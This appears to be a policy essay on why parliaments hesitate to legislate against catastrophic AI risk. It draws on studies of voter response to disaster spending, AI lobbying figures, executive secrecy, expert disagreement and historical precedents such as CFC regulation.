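Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The chance of it happening during a five-year parliamentary term is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. A government that halves the yearly risk lowers this to 2.5%. This would prevent a disaster in only about one term in 41, and even then voters would not see what had been prevented, although they would see the cost in every term.

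Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested how American voters respond to disaster spending. They matched the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly every US county with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They distinguished relief, which helps people after a disaster, from preparedness, which pays for things like flood defences beforehand. They then compared changes in each county's vote with changes in its funding, allowing for national swings.

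Voters rewarded relief spending: when it rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. By the study's estimate, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on the vote, although each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These figures are rough, since the margin of error on the $7 estimate runs from less than $2 to about $13, and further spending might prevent less damage per dollar than the average.

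The US government favoured the spending that won votes, with an average of $3.05 billion a year going to relief and $195 million to preparedness. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the agency had shifted towards relief partly because people had criticised it for failing victims after an earthquake in 1989 and a hurricane in 1992.

The study gives little support to the idea that voters are short-sighted, since spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters may instead reward money they receive personally. The only relief that won votes was money paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Money to help whole communities clear debris won no more votes than spending on preparedness.

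*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey that asked 2,932 American adults what they wanted instead of inferring it from elections. Of these, 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% would put relief first. Majorities favoured prevention regardless of party or trust in government, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Respondents also rated hypothetical governors seeking re-election. A governor who raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention gained 3.3 times as much support as one who did so for relief.

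Every respondent in the experiment learned what the governor had done, but real voters seldom hear about a flood barrier until it fails. Gilens and colleagues also examined eleven real referendums on disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. At that rate, they would have approved about eight.

The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but do not know whom to credit for it. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the public and state legislators. They found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. As Gilens and colleagues point out, the legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

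Telling voters about the benefits of disaster preparedness slightly raises their support for it. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Those who received no information gave preparedness about $44 million on average. Those who first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave it about $5 million more. Living through a disaster made no clear difference, so a near miss with AI might not change many voters' minds.

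Legislators do seem to react to disasters. In *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini found that members of the US Congress were more likely to back environmental regulation in the year after a hurricane hit their district. Doing so lost them votes, and the change came mainly from members with safe seats, who could lose votes and still win. Such members may be the best people to sponsor a law on a remote risk.

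All this evidence comes from the United States and concerns dangers that voters already know. A levee also creates jobs and gives a mayor a finished project to show voters. Preventing a disaster with AI or a pathogen would more often mean forbidding an activity, and it is uncertain whether voters who support levees would reward politicians for that.

### Too little time and knowledge

A member of the US House represents about 760,000 people and can employ at most 18 permanent staff, many of whom deal with constituents' problems. A member who has one evening to prepare for a vote on computing thresholds cannot judge the text without help, and will probably follow the party or whoever supplied the clearest briefing.

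In June 2023, only 23% of British MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, though 44% felt optimistic about it, according to a YouGov survey in Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy, also commissioned a YouGov survey of over 100 MPs about particular uses of AI. In *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?*, Carter reports that 67% of them were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. Neither finding measures what MPs think about catastrophic risk. The 2023 survey is also old for a subject that changes this quickly, and its 23% figure depends on MPs judging their own understanding, which people do poorly.

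Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff and found uneven knowledge of AI and significant gaps in awareness of how to govern it, according to the IPU. The assembly used the results to plan training, a cheap step that most parliaments could copy.

Legislators vote on medicines and pensions without mastering either, because they can rely on specialist colleagues. Ignorance of AI also seems fairly easy to reduce. More than 100 British legislators signed ControlAI's statement, most of them after a short briefing, but signing it gave them no power to pass a law. Technology assessment offices can improve the advice that members get, but the US Congress has more expert staff than almost any other legislature, and this has not made it act sooner.

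### The price of acting alone

A safety rule might cost a country £1 billion a year in lost business and prevent £5 billion a year of expected harm worldwide. If a tenth of that harm would fall on the country itself, it would lose £1 billion to gain £500 million. If ten such countries passed the rule together, each would still lose £1 billion but would gain £5 billion. Each has a reason to wait for the others, and that reason is stronger if it thinks a rival would build a weapon while the rule slowed its own work.

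*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a UN advisory body, argues that AI needs a global approach because it crosses borders. The argument is reasonable, but parliaments can use it as an excuse for doing nothing at home. Fear of acting alone can even lead parliaments to abandon an existing agreement, as it did when five voted to leave the landmine treaty.

The fear that regulation will drive companies abroad is sometimes exaggerated. The EU passed its AI Act without waiting for the United States or China. It could do so because the act covers anyone who sells AI systems in the EU, so a company cannot escape it by moving its headquarters. A country with a small market has less influence, since companies can stop selling there. Belgium's arms industry warned that if the country banned cluster munitions, a neighbour would take over production at once, yet within five years all of Belgium's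 neighbours had joined the treaty against them.

A parliament can also make its promise conditional. In 2007 EU leaders committed to cutting emissions by 20% by 2020, and offered 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. The EU kept the lower target because its leaders judged that the others had not done enough. The condition protected European industry from having to make the deeper cuts alone, but it did not persuade other countries to act. An AI law could similarly set strict limits that take effect only once certain other countries have adopted them. This would be safer than an unconditional ban for a parliament worried about acting alone, though it might not persuade other countries either.

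### What companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the leading AI chipmaker, Nvidia, each spent more on lobbying the US government between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) describe the companies' filings.

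| Company | Spending, July to September 2026 | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Export controls, competition policy, quantum computing |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | Export controls, children's safety online, who pays for data centres' electricity |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, copyright |

These amounts add up to $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million, and Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods. By the group's count, the three companies' spending rose 61% in a year. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and reported spending at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

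Older technology companies still spend more. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Apple spent $3.1 million in the same three months. The number of lobbyists may matter as much as the money. More than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Lobbyists offer busy members a summary of the problem, a forecast of lost jobs and sometimes a finished amendment.

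It is harder to find out what the companies asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that listing a bill in a filing does not show whether a company supports it, and that spending does not prove influence. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the industry was trying to stop tougher regulation and shape the rules on testing new models.

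Anthropic and OpenAI asked British MPs for some binding rules in October, and Anthropic has funded a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safeguards, therefore went too far when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. But a company can sincerely support regulation and still lobby to weaken a particular bill, so legislators should judge companies by the amendments they propose.

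Lobbying can also fail. Leading AI companies could not persuade Congress to prohibit state AI laws, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). That proposal was simple and had attracted a lot of publicity. Companies probably have more influence over technical details that few people follow.

Companies can also offer promises in place of a law. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Members of Congress who would prefer not to legislate can now say that the industry has agreed to act responsibly.

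Public disclosure makes lobbying easier to study but does not necessarily reduce it, since American lobbying spending grew despite being disclosed. British voters cannot see comparable figures because Britain's statutory register covers consultants who lobby for clients but not companies' own staff.

### Security and secrecy

Governments have often made decisions about dangerous weapons without telling their parliaments. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb. Parliament learned of it sixteen months later, from a brief answer to a question the government had arranged. In the 1970s governments of both main parties worked on Chevaline, a secret upgrade to Britain's nuclear missiles. The Commons did not learn of it until January 1980, when the cost had reached about £1 billion.

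Ministers also have powers that let them act on AI without a vote. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS and Fakti.bg. Congress had already delegated those controls to the executive by statute, so officials did not need its approval. It makes sense to let the executive handle an emergency, because it can act in days and has seen the intelligence. But legislators may come to see all of AI policy as the executive's job.

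Parliaments have sometimes regained some control over security matters. The US Congress set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after investigators exposed abuses by the CIA and the FBI. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against a motion that could have led to air strikes on Syria, and the prime minister accepted the result although the law did not oblige him to.

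These precedents suggest that a parliament could insist on a vote before the state uses AI in certain weapons, or have a security-cleared committee question the officials who test frontier models. Nobody has shown that these measures would work for AI, where companies hold much of the evidence. The committee would also be able to tell other members very little of what it learned, so they would have to take its conclusions on trust.

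### Experts who disagree

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5%. More than a third gave it at least 10%. Most of the invited researchers did not reply, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. A legislator could accurately cite this survey to argue either that disaster is unlikely or that the risk is intolerable.

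Disagreement about timing may hold parliaments back even more. A member who expects the danger in twenty years can consider it serious and still leave it to later parliaments.

Congress dealt with a similar dispute in the 1970s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this, and nobody had yet measured the damage. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and endanger the public. The next year, regulators used other recent laws to ban most CFC spray cans, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

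Congress decided how much evidence was enough to act and left an agency to judge whether scientists had it, so it did not have to decide which chemists were right. It could do this fairly easily because manufacturers had cheap substitutes for CFCs in spray cans. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder, and regulators did not restrict that use for another decade. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute, so a similar law would meet much stronger resistance from developers.

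### When restraint makes sense

Some legislators hold back for good reasons. An early law can lock in the wrong definition, as Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 did. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind when it set a speed limit of four miles an hour for self-propelled road vehicles and required someone to walk ahead of them with a red flag. It dropped the general requirement for a flag in 1878, but when light motor cars arrived, drivers still had to obey the speed limit and have someone walk in front until Parliament changed the law again in 1896.

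The EU narrowly avoided a similar mistake. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they added a chapter on such models before adopting the act in 2024. If they had finished two years earlier, Europe's main AI law would not have covered the most capable systems.

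A law against a danger that turns out to be small can also burden useful work. In the mid-1970s many people feared that scientists who moved genes between organisms would create new diseases. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the work, but Congress passed none of them. The experiments proved much safer than feared, and by 1982 doctors could prescribe human insulin made by modified bacteria, which some of the bills might have delayed.

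But in that case Congress had safeguards to rely on as well as luck. Scientists had paused the riskiest experiments themselves, and the National Institutes of Health had issued safety rules that bound anyone it funded, including most university researchers. AI companies raise their money privately, so a parliament that declines to legislate has no such rules to fall back on.

Parliaments also have reason to be cautious because emergency powers can be abused. A minister who can halt a company's work because of a danger that outsiders cannot assess could use the same power against a critic or a favoured firm's competitor. Sobel's draft bill is open to this objection because its emergency directions are renewable and it includes no specific right of appeal.

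A parliament that waits for an AI disaster before legislating may act as quickly, and with as little dissent, as the US Congress did after the attacks of September 2001. Within seven weeks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Members who write the law before a disaster have time to add a right of appeal to a judge, a limit on how long an order can last and a vote on renewing it.

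### If the first disaster cannot be undone

People who want to postpone a law usually expect to know more later, but a parliament cannot learn from a disaster that destroys the country.

Suppose a law would cost Britain £2 billion a year for five years and remove a 0.5% chance of disaster in that time. The £10 billion total would be worth spending if the disaster would cost more than £2 trillion, about two thirds of Britain's annual economic output. A catastrophe that killed a large part of the population would cost far more. Parliament could repeal the law if the danger turned out to be imaginary, but it could not reverse a catastrophe.

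The weak point in this calculation is the 0.5%, because nobody knows the true figure. If the chance were one in 20,000, the disaster would have to cost £200 trillion to justify the law. Supporters could answer that human survival is worth more than any sum, but then the slightest chance of extinction would justify any law, including laws against purely imagined dangers. The law might also fail to prevent the disaster, or make it more likely by driving research to a less careful country. Some of the law's harms would also be permanent, since repeal could not help patients who had died because a medicine arrived five years late.

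The argument therefore shows that parliament need not wait for proof before acting, but it does not show that a ban is right. It much more strongly supports cheap measures that produce evidence, such as a duty to report incidents and a right for public testers to examine models. Parliament would want that evidence whether the optimists or the pessimists were right. It could also vote in advance on what should happen if testers found a particular capability, so that ministers would not have to invent a response during a crisis.

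A deadline for reviewing the law would reduce the risk of keeping a bad definition. France's parliament passed its first bioethics laws in 1994 and required itself to re-examine them within five years. It took ten years, and revised them again in 2011 and 2021, but the deadline probably helped bring legislators back to the subject. A ten-year gap would be far too long for AI. A safer clause would make the detailed limits expire unless parliament renewed them, while keeping the duty to report incidents in force.
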